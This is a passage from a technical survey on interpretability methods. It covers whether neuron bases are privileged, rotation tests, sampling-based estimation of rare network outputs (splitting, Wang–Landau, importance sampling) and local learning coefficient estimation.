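*Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, also sorts other parts of training by whether they depend on the neuron basis. Weight decay doesn't, because rotations leave the sum of squared weights unchanged. Drawing each initial weight from a uniform distribution introduces a dependence, because the joint distribution of the weights has corners in particular directions. Gaussian initial weights avoid this.

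Training the same model with Adam and with SGD tests the explanation directly. In a 12-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories, Adam produced an excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) above 100, while with SGD and momentum it stayed near zero throughout training. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is probably why nobody has repeated the comparison on a large model. The result leaves little doubt that Adam causes the outliers in this small model, but it doesn't explain how Adam's steps produce them or what purpose the outliers serve.

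Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that Adam's dependence on coordinates affects training from the first step. Each attention head scores pairs of tokens using the product W_QᵀW_K of two weight matrices, so multiplying both by the same rotation leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47, with the same data in the same order. The two networks in a pair differed only by such rotations, and they stayed equivalent under SGD, apart from rounding. Under Adam, the gap between them after one step was four orders of magnitude larger than for a pair that differed only by tiny random noise, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%.

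A version of Adam with one shared step size for all weights kept the networks equivalent, so the cause is the separate scaling of each weight. These results concern attention heads, not residual stream outliers, but the mechanism is the same.

Adam can also depend on the coordinates of the data. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) studies a classification problem on which earlier work had found that adaptive methods did better. After almost any small rotation of the data, an adaptive method learned a linear classifier further from the best possible one than gradient descent did. Changing the coordinates of the weights according to the gradients before training removed this dependence.

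In a 2026 post, Guda uses the word "privileged" more broadly, to describe directions defined by the model's own prediction. A language model scores each token by comparing the last residual-stream vector with a vector for that token, and Guda takes the predicted token's vector as a reference direction. This definition doesn't depend on the choice of basis, because the token vectors rotate with the stream.

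The reference direction is about 84–87° away from the directions in which activations vary most. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of 90° apart, so an angle this large shouldn't be surprising, though Guda finds it so. The reference direction may even be closer to the main directions of variation than chance would predict. When Guda scrambled the directions of greatest variation (after removing the reference direction), the first generated word changed for 64% of prompts, while scrambling 12 random directions usually had no effect for about 20 tokens. But the random directions carry much less variation, so the comparison doesn't show that the reference direction itself is what matters.

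### Whether neurons are good units

A privileged basis may not be useful for explanation. For instance, outliers make residual-stream coordinates statistically unusual but don't give them meanings. In 2026, the disagreement is mostly about whether interpretability needs learned directions, such as those of sparse autoencoders, or can use a model's existing coordinates.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for using neurons as the units of analysis. They looked for small circuits, which are sets of units that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. The main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right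 verb remained, and how much remained when they removed the circuit instead.

Arora and colleagues' main finding is that circuits are about 100 times smaller when they are built from the activations inside an MLP layer, just after the nonlinear step, instead of from the layer's output. Earlier comparisons used the output, which is a vector in the residual stream's coordinates. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which is roughly the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. They obtained similar results with two Gemma models.

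They also reproduced an earlier case study in which a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 with large effects, and these formed groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

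This is convincing evidence that circuits of neurons can be small, but not yet that the neuron axes are the reason, because the main comparison doesn't include a random rotation of the MLP activations. The MLP outputs are only a partial control, since they have 4,096 coordinates instead of 14,336 and come after another matrix. A small circuit also doesn't imply that each neuron has one meaning. Two hundred neurons could be enough for verb agreement even if each one takes part in many unrelated behaviours.

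An older comparison supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compared how well several sets of directions in GPT-2 medium represent linguistic concepts, such as plural nouns. The activations inside the MLP layers represented these concepts best. Kearney notes that theorists had already expected this because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately.

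In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla proposes that the sign of each residual stream coordinate encodes what a token means and its size encodes how confident the model is. The method requires no training. To find the coordinates for a category such as animals, it runs each token in the vocabulary by itself through the model and looks for coordinates whose sign separates 50 example tokens from all the others. A new token's score is the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign.

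The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member. Across 175 categories and four language models, the average AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99. On one layer of Gemma 3-4B, the sign method reached 0.952, compared with 0.824 for the best single feature of a sparse autoencoder. This comparison favors the sign method, which combines about 200 coordinates. A trained combination of 20 autoencoder features reached 0.958.

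Nalagatla checked that untrained models don't give these results, but didn't rotate the activations of a trained model. Scores could well stay high after a rotation, because the signs of many coordinates can together give a strong signal even if each is only weakly informative. Suppose every coordinate shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation when a token is an animal. Each sign then matches the expected one for 54% of animal tokens and 50% of other tokens. If the coordinates are independent, counting matches over 2,560 of them gives an AUC of 0.998.

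Other evidence in the paper has the same problem. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression at recognising the categories, which suggests that the categories are linearly separable, but they would be just as separable in any rotated coordinates. Flipping the signs of a category's coordinates made the model less likely to produce words from that category, though usually only when hundreds of coordinates were flipped together. Flipping that many reverses much of the vector's component along the category's direction, and we could do much the same in another basis.

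The result that depends most on the basis is the average AUC of the best single coordinate, which was 0.77 to 0.84 depending on the model. A rotation that spreads categories evenly over all coordinates should lower this AUC, so this is the result to test. Nalagatla claims only that the standard basis is good enough for reading features, not that it is the best or only suitable one, and the results support this claim fairly well.

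Learned bases start from the opposite assumption. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, wanted a basis that would not depend on how the weights happen to be written. They start at the last layer and work backwards. In each layer:

1. They find the directions in which activations vary most, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
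2. They compute the Jacobian from these directions to the new coordinates of the next layer, for every input in the data.
3. They stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix and use its right singular vectors as the new axes, dropping the ones with almost no effect on the next layer.

Singular vectors are useful because they separate interactions. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) connects both inputs to both outputs. Along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), it multiplies by 3 and by 1, so in these coordinates each input affects only one output. This separation is exact for a single Jacobian, but only approximate when different inputs have different Jacobians.

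The procedure also removes the freedom discussed at the start of this section. After step 1, any two ways of writing the same layer differ by at most a rotation, and step 3 fixes that rotation except for signs and ties between equal singular values.

Bushnaq and colleagues found sparser interactions than with ordinary principal components in a small transformer that does modular addition and in a CIFAR-10 image classifier, but no substantial improvement in sparsity or interpretability in two language models. So a description can be independent of the coordinates and still not explain much. One possible reason for the language model results is that their basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, while language models may represent many more features than that. Sparse autoencoders don't have this restriction, but they require extra training and reconstruct the activations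 imperfectly.

Researchers can also train a network to have meaningful coordinates. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes training with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros generally fills it with nonzero entries, so this training strongly favours the existing axes, including those of the residual stream. The resulting circuits often contain neurons and residual coordinates that match natural concepts, but the models are less capable for their size.

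Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different spaces. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinearity makes neurons special, and there is fairly strong evidence that they are useful units. In the residual stream, the axes are special mainly because of the optimiser, and it is much less clear that they are useful for explanation. A rotation test would help in both cases.

### Running a rotation test

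The test computes a numerical score in the neuron basis and in random bases, then compares the values. The score could be the size of the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour or the AUC of the best coordinate.

1. **Prepare the activations.** Collect the layer's activations and subtract their average. A coordinate that is always 20 would otherwise add a constant of about 0.56 to a typical coordinate after rotation, if there are 1,280 of them, and this could hide the signs. In an MLP layer, also repeat the whole test with every neuron rescaled to the same variance.
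2. **Draw a random rotation Q.** Fill a square matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and compute its QR decomposition, flipping signs so that the diagonal of the triangular factor is positive. Strictly speaking, this also produces reflections, which do no harm here.
3. **Leave the function unchanged.** Multiply the activations by Q and undo this with Qᵀ before the next matrix. In an MLP layer, insert Q after the nonlinear step, because rotating before it would change the function. Check that the network's outputs agree up to rounding.
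4. **Repeat the entire analysis.** Choose thresholds, select coordinates and fit any classifiers again in the rotated basis. Keeping the coordinates selected in the neuron basis would make the rotated result look worse than it is.
5. **Use at least 19 rotations.** If the neuron basis were no different from a random one, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of them.

If the score stays the same, the description doesn't depend on the basis, and a good score isn't evidence in favour of neurons. If the neuron basis does clearly better, its axes differ from random directions in a way that affects this score. A learned basis might do better still, so that should be the next comparison. If the neuron basis does worse, the features are probably spread over many neurons, and interpreting neurons one at a time is likely to be misleading.

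A few extreme coordinates can by themselves produce a difference between the neuron basis and a rotated one. Rotating only the remaining coordinates shows whether the difference persists. If the score drops sharply after a rotation of a few degrees, the result depends on exact alignment with the axes, while a gradual decline suggests that the features lie only roughly along them.

For region counts, rotating the path is easier than rotating the network. The test uses paths from one starting point in many random directions, plus some perpendicular to the boundaries of individual neurons, and measures the number of crossings and the sum of the jumps in slope along each path. If the ratio of crossings to summed jumps changes systematically with direction, the count partly reflects how the neurons are oriented, as it did for the bowl.

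None of these tests shows why the axes are special. To find out whether the optimiser is responsible, one can adapt Singh's protocol to the residual stream of a model small enough to train several times. The main comparison is between the original and a copy whose initial weights have been rotated. Three other copies serve as controls. An unchanged copy checks the code, a copy with noise of about 10⁻⁷ added to its weights shows how far rounding errors can grow, and a copy with new random weights shows how far apart unrelated runs end up. If the rotated copy separates from the original much faster than the noisy copy does, the training procedure depends on the coordinates. Repeating the experiment with SGD shows whether Adam is the cause.

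## Sampling inputs to describe the output

We can describe a network's output by choosing a distribution over inputs, running the network on random draws from it and recording how often each output occurs. The result doesn't depend on the neuron basis, because rotating or rescaling hidden neurons without changing the network's function leaves the frequency of each output unchanged. This method also works for networks with attention or smooth activation functions, which have no exact linear regions. But the result depends on the distribution we choose, and rare outputs may never appear in the sample.

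### The choice of distribution

If we spread inputs evenly from 0 to 2, the tent's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If we spread them from −10 to 10, 90% of the outputs are exactly zero. The next table shows how often the tent's output exceeds 0.99, which happens only within 0.01 of its peak at x = 1.

| Inputs spread evenly over | Share of outputs above 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0 |
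| 0.7 to 1.1 | 5% |
| 0 to 2 | 1% |
| −10 to 10 | 0.1% |

All four answers are correct. Around x = 0.9, the event is impossible within a radius of 0.05, fairly common within a radius of 0.2, and rare again when we sample much more widely.

The output distribution doesn't show where the function changes or how quickly. For inputs between 0 and 2, the straight line x/2 has the same output distribution as the tent, and so does a sawtooth with a thousand teeth of height 1. Sampling outputs therefore can't replace measuring slope or curvature, but it can show how often a particular output occurs.

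When a network has many inputs, uniform samples tend to have similar averages. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image independently takes a random value from 0 to 255, the average brightness is about 127.5, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 between images. Real digit images are mostly black and have a much lower average, so uniform sampling practically never produces one.

### Plain Monte Carlo

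Plain Monte Carlo draws N independent inputs and reports the share for which an event occurs. If the event has probability p, the relative standard error is

√((1 − p)/(pN)).

Estimating an event's probability p with a relative error of 10% takes 900 samples if p = 0.1 and about 10⁸ if p = 10⁻⁶. If the event never occurs in N samples, we can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below about 3/N.

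For example, a network might add up 20 inputs, each 0 or 1. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations gives an output of 20, so if we choose each input by a fair coin flip, this output has a probability of just under 10⁻⁶.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it to estimate how often random changes to an input make a network fail. They need a score s(x) that measures how close the network is to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For a classifier, s is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. The method then works as follows:

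1. Draw N inputs from the chosen distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% of them reach, or zero if that is lower, and record the fraction that reach it.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below the level. (If the chosen distribution isn't uniform, the rule for accepting steps must also account for this.)
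5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

For the adding network, we could use these six levels:

| Sum at least | Number of inputs | Share of the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 137,980 | 0.132 |
| 15 | 21,700 | 0.157 |
| 17 | 1,351 | 0.062 |
| 18 | 211 | 0.156 |
| 19 | 21 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.048 |

None of these fractions is hard to estimate. Suppose for simplicity that there are six levels of probability 0.1, with 10,000 independent samples at each. Each estimated fraction then has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. The six variances add up to about 0.0054, so the relative error of the product is about 7%. This takes 60,000 samples, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 185 million for the same accuracy.

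The 7% error estimate is too low because the samples aren't independent. Each survivor has about ten copies, which start in the same place and separate only through the random steps. In the adding network, once the sum has to be at least 19, an input with one zero can move only by flipping that zero, so the walk rejects 19 out of 20 proposed steps. If the copies hardly moved, each of the last five levels would count as only about 1,000 independent samples, and the error would rise to about 21%.

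Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, so the random steps that refill one level take ten million runs of the network, and the five refills needed here take 50 million. Plain Monte Carlo would need only about four times as many runs for a probability of 10⁻⁶. The advantage of splitting grows for rarer events, since making an event ten times rarer adds one level to splitting but multiplies the number of runs plain Monte Carlo needs by ten.

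Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples took about three minutes per property and found no violations for eight of them. The two methods gave similar probabilities for the more common violations, so splitting seems to have had little bias there. Splitting needed more random steps per level on networks with more inputs.

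They also tracked a digit classifier while training it to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures under random changes of up to 0.2 became rarer, but those under changes of up to 0.3 became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. Robustness to changes of one size therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness to changes of another.

If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a minimum and report zero. For the digit classifier, the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹). A reported zero doesn't rule out a deliberate attack. Suppose a score depends linearly and equally strongly on all 784 pixels, and the class changes when the score moves by half the most that the allowed changes can move it. An attacker can change the class by moving every pixel halfway to its limit in the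 right direction. Random changes mostly cancel, so the probability that they move the score this far is about 10⁻¹⁴¹, which is below the minimum, and the method would report zero. Webb and colleagues say that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more when there is an effective adversary.

### The density of states

Splitting estimates the probability of a single event. We can estimate how often each output occurs, including the rarest, using the density of states, which in physics is the number of configurations a system has at each energy. For a network, it is the number of inputs that give each output. In the adding network, 184,756 inputs give 10, 20 inputs give 19, and one gives 20.

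The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates these numbers with a random walk that should visit every output equally often. Such a walk has to favour outputs that few inputs produce, but we don't know in advance which ones these are. The algorithm therefore learns this during the walk. It keeps an estimate S of the logarithm of the number of inputs for each output, and a count H of recent visits. For the adding network:

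1. Set S and H to zero for every sum, start from any input, and choose an increment, such as 1.
2. Propose flipping one random input. If this changes the sum from E to E′, accept it with probability min(1, e^(S(E) − S(E′))).
3. Add the increment to S, and 1 to H, for the sum at which the walk now is, even if it rejected the flip.
4. When H is roughly flat (for example, when every count is at least 80% of the average), reset H to zero and halve the increment. Keep S and continue.
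5. Stop when the increment is very small. After 20 halvings, it is about 10⁻⁶.

At first, the walk spends most of its time near 10, because most inputs have sums near 10. Each visit raises S there, which makes the walk more likely to leave, so it eventually spreads to 0 and 20. Large increments speed this up but make S inaccurate, and smaller increments later correct this. Only differences in S affect the walk, so at the end we scale the estimated numbers of inputs to add up to 2²⁰.

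Once S is accurate, the walk visits sums of 19 and 20 equally often. From an input with sum 19, it chooses the one flip that leads to 20 with probability 1/20 and always accepts it. From 20, every flip leads to 19, but the walk accepts each with probability 1/20. The walk spends about one step in 21 at a sum of 20, whereas plain Monte Carlo would draw that sum about once in a million samples.

### Using gradients to choose the next input

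Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to image classifiers in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*. They first tried the original algorithm, which changes one random pixel at a time, on a small convolutional network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The network outputs a logit, a number that is strongly negative for a confident 0 and strongly positive for a confident 1. After 60 million steps, which took about ten days, the walk had covered only logits from −55 to −53.

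The walk gets stuck because almost every change to a random-looking image produces another random-looking image. A digit image has 784 × 255, or nearly 200,000, possible single-pixel changes, and very few of them move the output towards values the walk has rarely visited.

Liu and colleagues use the network's gradient to find these changes. They interpolate S between neighbouring outputs so that it has a slope, then use the chain rule to estimate how much each pixel change would lower S. The walk chooses changes with a large estimated drop more often. This preference would distort the result, so the acceptance probability becomes

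min(1, e^(S(x) − S(x′)) · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)),

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x.

In the adding network, a random flip has a 5% chance of choosing the last remaining zero. Liu and colleagues use a proposal rule from an earlier method, Gibbs-With-Gradients, which weights each flip by the exponential of half its estimated gain. Near a sum of 19, the correct S falls by about 2.6 per unit, so this weighting raises the chance of choosing the last zero to about 42%.

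To check the method, they trained a network on 5 × 5-pixel black-and-white images, for which they could list all 2²⁵ inputs. The estimated distribution matched the exact one almost perfectly. On the full-sized digits, the new sampler covered logits from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

Most images had logits around −55, so the network classified them as zeros with near certainty. Real test images had logits between −20 and 12, but sampled images with logits in this range were not recognisable either. Liu and colleagues inspected hundreds of sampled images and found no digits, although the network was 97.8% accurate on the test set.

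The sizes of the differences are less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that logits around 18 are rarer than those around −55 by a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰. But there are only 256⁷⁸⁴, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, possible images of this size, so the frequencies of two outputs that both occur can't differ by more than that factor. The estimate comes from the fifth round of sampling and presumably hadn't converged.

The results support Liu and colleagues' warning about detecting unfamiliar inputs, since a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence would accept a vast number of meaningless images. Their further conclusion, that the network doesn't understand the structure of digits, is harder to justify, because the network had only two classes, with no "neither" output, and its training data contained no noise. They also noticed that backgrounds got darker as the logit rose, and suspect that the network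 relies on the background. That reliance may be partly legitimate, since a handwritten 1 usually contains less ink than a 0.

They repeated the experiment with a larger network, ResNet-18, which classified every test image correctly. In the first round, they found logits from about −220 to −33 and then a sharp drop, so they sampled the range from −30 to 20 separately. The sampler had not converged, and they avoid drawing conclusions from the results. They also have no proof that combining the two methods preserves each method's convergence guarantees.

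### Combining output counts with human judgement

A follow-up from the same group uses people to judge the sampled inputs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, divide the outputs of a language model into narrow bins, estimate the relative number of inputs ρ in each, and ask people what share r of a bin's sampled texts are understandable. The output here is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is low for text that the model finds likely. Among all texts below a threshold, the understandable share (the precision) is

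Σ rρ / Σ ρ.

The largest bin usually dominates this result. If 90% of the 1,000 texts in one bin make sense and 10% of the million texts in the next bin do, their combined precision is 10.1%. A model can therefore get a low score even if it does well on the texts it is most confident about.

Liu and colleagues replaced Wang–Landau with parallel tempering, which runs several random walks and lets them exchange positions. Some walks are strongly biased toward high-probability texts, while others explore more freely. Reweighting the samples afterwards removes this bias. On a small model with 10⁸ possible inputs, the estimates were very close to a full count.

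They then sampled texts of 25 tokens from two sizes of GPT-2 and two Llama models, and texts of 100 tokens from GPT-2 only. The texts with the highest likelihood under the smaller GPT-2 mostly repeated the same words, so people judged only texts from a middle range of outputs. The result therefore depends on the chosen range as well as on the model. Llama 1 had a larger share of understandable texts within its range than Llama 2, but with about 30 texts per bin, each share can have a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so a small difference between two models may well be chance.

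A sentiment classifier gave a clearer result. It was 91% accurate on film reviews, but many of the sampled texts it confidently rated positive were strings of positive words without sentence structure. As with the digits, the test set did not show how the network handles inputs unlike its training data.

### Rare outputs of language models

For safety, a rare output may matter more than the typical ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a language model would rank a particular token first when its input tokens are drawn independently at random. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight types of input, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each combination of model and input type, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

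They measured the true probabilities with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs but allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536). An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 2³² runs, so the smallest "true" values can be off by half.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common and multiplies each hit by p/q to correct for this. In the adding network, setting each input to 1 with probability 0.95 gives a sum of 20 in 36% of samples. About 180 samples, instead of 10⁸, are then enough for a relative error of 10%.

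The simpler of these methods samples each token independently. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, and samples helpful tokens more often. The other method uses a random walk over whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The simpler method did better on small models and the random walk did better on larger ones, where Wu and Hilton believe interactions between tokens matter more.

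The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary samples instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each final activation vector into two parts that are uncorrelated over the samples, then treats the parts as independent. This lets it combine the first part of any vector with the second part of any other, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

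However, uncorrelated parts need not be independent. If a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a², then a and b are uncorrelated. Treating them as independent would assign a probability of 2/9 to a = 0 and b = 1, which can't occur together.

In the experiments, both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition. The remaining method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, did barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimate for a token with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of the other tokens. Someone without known probabilities couldn't make this adjustment and should expect larger errors.

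They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the event. Their example is a model that computes the cryptographic hash SHA-256. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. An estimate that uses the model's internal structure could also provide a new training objective, whereas training to reduce an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training.

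### Estimating outputs from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked, has since concentrated on calculating output statistics from a network's weights. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the catastrophe directly takes about 10¹⁸ runs, but roughly estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only a few million.

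The saving requires the events to be independent. If one input in a billion triggers all three, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the product. This would be hard to detect from the separate probabilities, because each would rise by only 0.1%.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. People don't have to be able to understand the explanation. The algorithm should derive its estimates from the structure, without relying on a few inputs being representative. ARC calls this requirement "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of it.

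The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a 2026 paper from ARC, considers ReLU networks without biases, with independent standard Gaussian inputs. The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron with weight vector w is then Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w‖, so the neuron's average output is exactly ‖w‖/√(2π). The next layer's average pre-activations follow by multiplying by its weights. If such a pre-activation were Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, its average after the ReLU would be

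μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below its argument.

In a wide network, the pre-activations are close to, but not exactly, Gaussian. Cumulant propagation therefore tracks their cumulants, which include means, variances, covariances and similar statistics for three or more neurons. It passes them from layer to layer without running the network on any input. More accurate answers require higher-order cumulants.

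For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling to an error of about ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that takes time proportional to n/ε² when the required accuracy is high enough. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. It could also estimate, with a relative error below 30%, some probabilities 100 times smaller than one over the number of samples. It still often ran slower than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised it for the hardware.

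This is good evidence that calculation can beat sampling for wide random networks, but much weaker evidence that it can for trained ones. Training can make particular high-order relationships between neurons important, and the algorithm leaves out most of these. ARC reports substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, but calls that a narrow setting. The problem is also unsolved for very deep random networks, whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

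### Signs of a failed estimate

An estimate based on a random walk can look precise and still be badly wrong. The most common cause is poor mixing, where the walk moves too slowly between different kinds of input. Roughly equal visit counts across output values don't rule this out if they cover only the values the walk has already found. A better check is to plot the output against the step number and count the round trips between the lowest and highest values. If there are only two or three, the estimate rests on very little independent information, even after millions of steps. For splitting, one can double the number of random steps per level and see whether the estimate changes.

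The result also shouldn't depend on where the walk starts. Walks over images can start from noise, a blank image and several real images, and their results should agree within the expected error. Agreement doesn't prove the results are correct, however, because every run may miss the same inputs. Suppose we estimate the probability that the adding network's inputs are all equal, again making each input 1 with probability 0.95. We would practically never see all 20 inputs be zero, so every run would give about half the true probability, with little spread between runs.

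Splitting has a similar weakness. If one input in 100,000 causes a failure and nearby inputs score no higher than average, 10,000 starting points will all miss the failures about 90% of the time. At later levels, the walks then move towards inputs that come close to failing but don't fail. Starting some of the walks from known failures can reveal this problem.

It also helps to look at the inputs behind an estimate. If they are mostly noise or repeated words, we may learn little about normal use from the estimate, even if it is correct for the chosen distribution. Repeating the calculation with a distribution closer to real inputs shows how much the choice of distribution matters. The total is also worth checking, because a density of states can't contain more inputs than exist. On a network small enough to list every input, the sampler should reproduce the exact counts.

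## Sampling the weights around a trained network

We can instead keep the data fixed and vary the weights, to see how many networks close to the trained one fit the data almost as well. If most small changes to the weights barely affect the loss (the average error that training reduces), the data determine the weights only loosely.

### Volume and tolerance

Let w* be a local minimum of the loss L, averaged over the data distribution. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is below L(w*) + ε. This volume depends on an arbitrary tolerance, so Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, look at how fast it shrinks. As ε goes to zero,

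V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. If m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights takes λ more bits. The formula comes from Watanabe's singular learning theory, which covers models where many weight settings compute the same function.

Three simple losses show how the LLC works:

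- **L = w².** The loss is below ε when |w| < √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.
- **L = w⁴.** The interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The bottom of this valley is flatter, and for small ε there is more room in it.
- **L = w₁²w₂².** The loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε, a cross-shaped set around the two axes. Within the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, its area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). So λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

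For an ordinary bowl, w₁² + w₂², the region with loss below ε has area πε, so λ = 1. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, the highest LLC a smooth loss in d dimensions can have at a minimum. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a low LLC means low effective complexity.

The third loss arises when the network f(x) = w₁w₂x learns to output zero. If it learns f(x) = x instead, the good weights form a narrow strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and λ is still 1/2 but m = 1. Moving along the curve makes one weight larger and the other smaller, as in the neuron rescaling discussed earlier.

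Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Unlike the sum of squared weights, it therefore doesn't change when we rescale a ReLU neuron.

### The estimator

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. But if we draw weights with probability proportional to exp(−tL(w)), the average of t(L(w) − L(w*)) approaches λ as t grows. For w² and w⁴ it is exactly 1/2 and 1/4. Lau and colleagues turn this into a practical method for a network trained on n examples:

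1. Record the trained weights w* and their training loss.
2. Define a probability density over weights proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), called a tempered posterior. The inverse temperature β = 1/log n sets how strongly it favours low loss, and γ ties the samples to w*.
3. Draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data, changes the weights by −(η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)], and adds Gaussian noise of variance η to every weight.
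4. Discard the early steps, known as burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ(average loss − L(w*)).

Each step takes about as much compute as a training step. Besides γ and the step size η, one has to choose the batch size, the number of steps and the burn-in length.

The estimate describes one finite tolerance, whereas the definition takes a limit. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an estimate of 1,000 means that the sampled networks' loss is on average 0.22 higher than the original's, which isn't always negligible. The multiplicity also causes an error. For w₁²w₂² on the square, exact sampling at this temperature gives about 0.40 instead of 0.5, even without the γ term.

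The choice of γ matters more. If the loss along some direction u is ½hu², that direction contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 when nβh is much larger than γ, and close to zero when it is much smaller. In a bowl-shaped valley, the estimator therefore roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves by more than γ/(nβ), and halves the result. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends a γ weak enough for the samples to cover the valley but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring ones.

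The γ term also weakens the invariance, because it measures distance in the original coordinates. Rescaling a neuron changes h without changing the function, which can move a direction across the threshold. But Lau and colleagues confirmed scale invariance in an experiment, so the effect may be small with well-chosen settings.

### Known cases and signs of failure

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. Mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficients of these networks, and the estimates agreed well with them for up to 100 million weights, even when w* was only a minimum found by training. In a small ReLU network, sampling with small batches was as accurate as sampling with the full data set.

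Nobody knows the true LLC of an ordinary image classifier, so Lau and colleagues only compared estimates between versions of ResNet18 they trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and a higher test accuracy. Most versions had a training loss near zero, so the LLC can differ between networks with almost the same training loss. But each setting changed both the LLC and the accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a low LLC causes good generalisation.

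Some failures are easy to recognise. If the estimate is negative, the walk found weights with a lower loss than w*, so w* wasn't a minimum. An estimate above half the number of weights is impossible for a smooth loss. If the loss is still climbing when sampling ends, the burn-in was too short.

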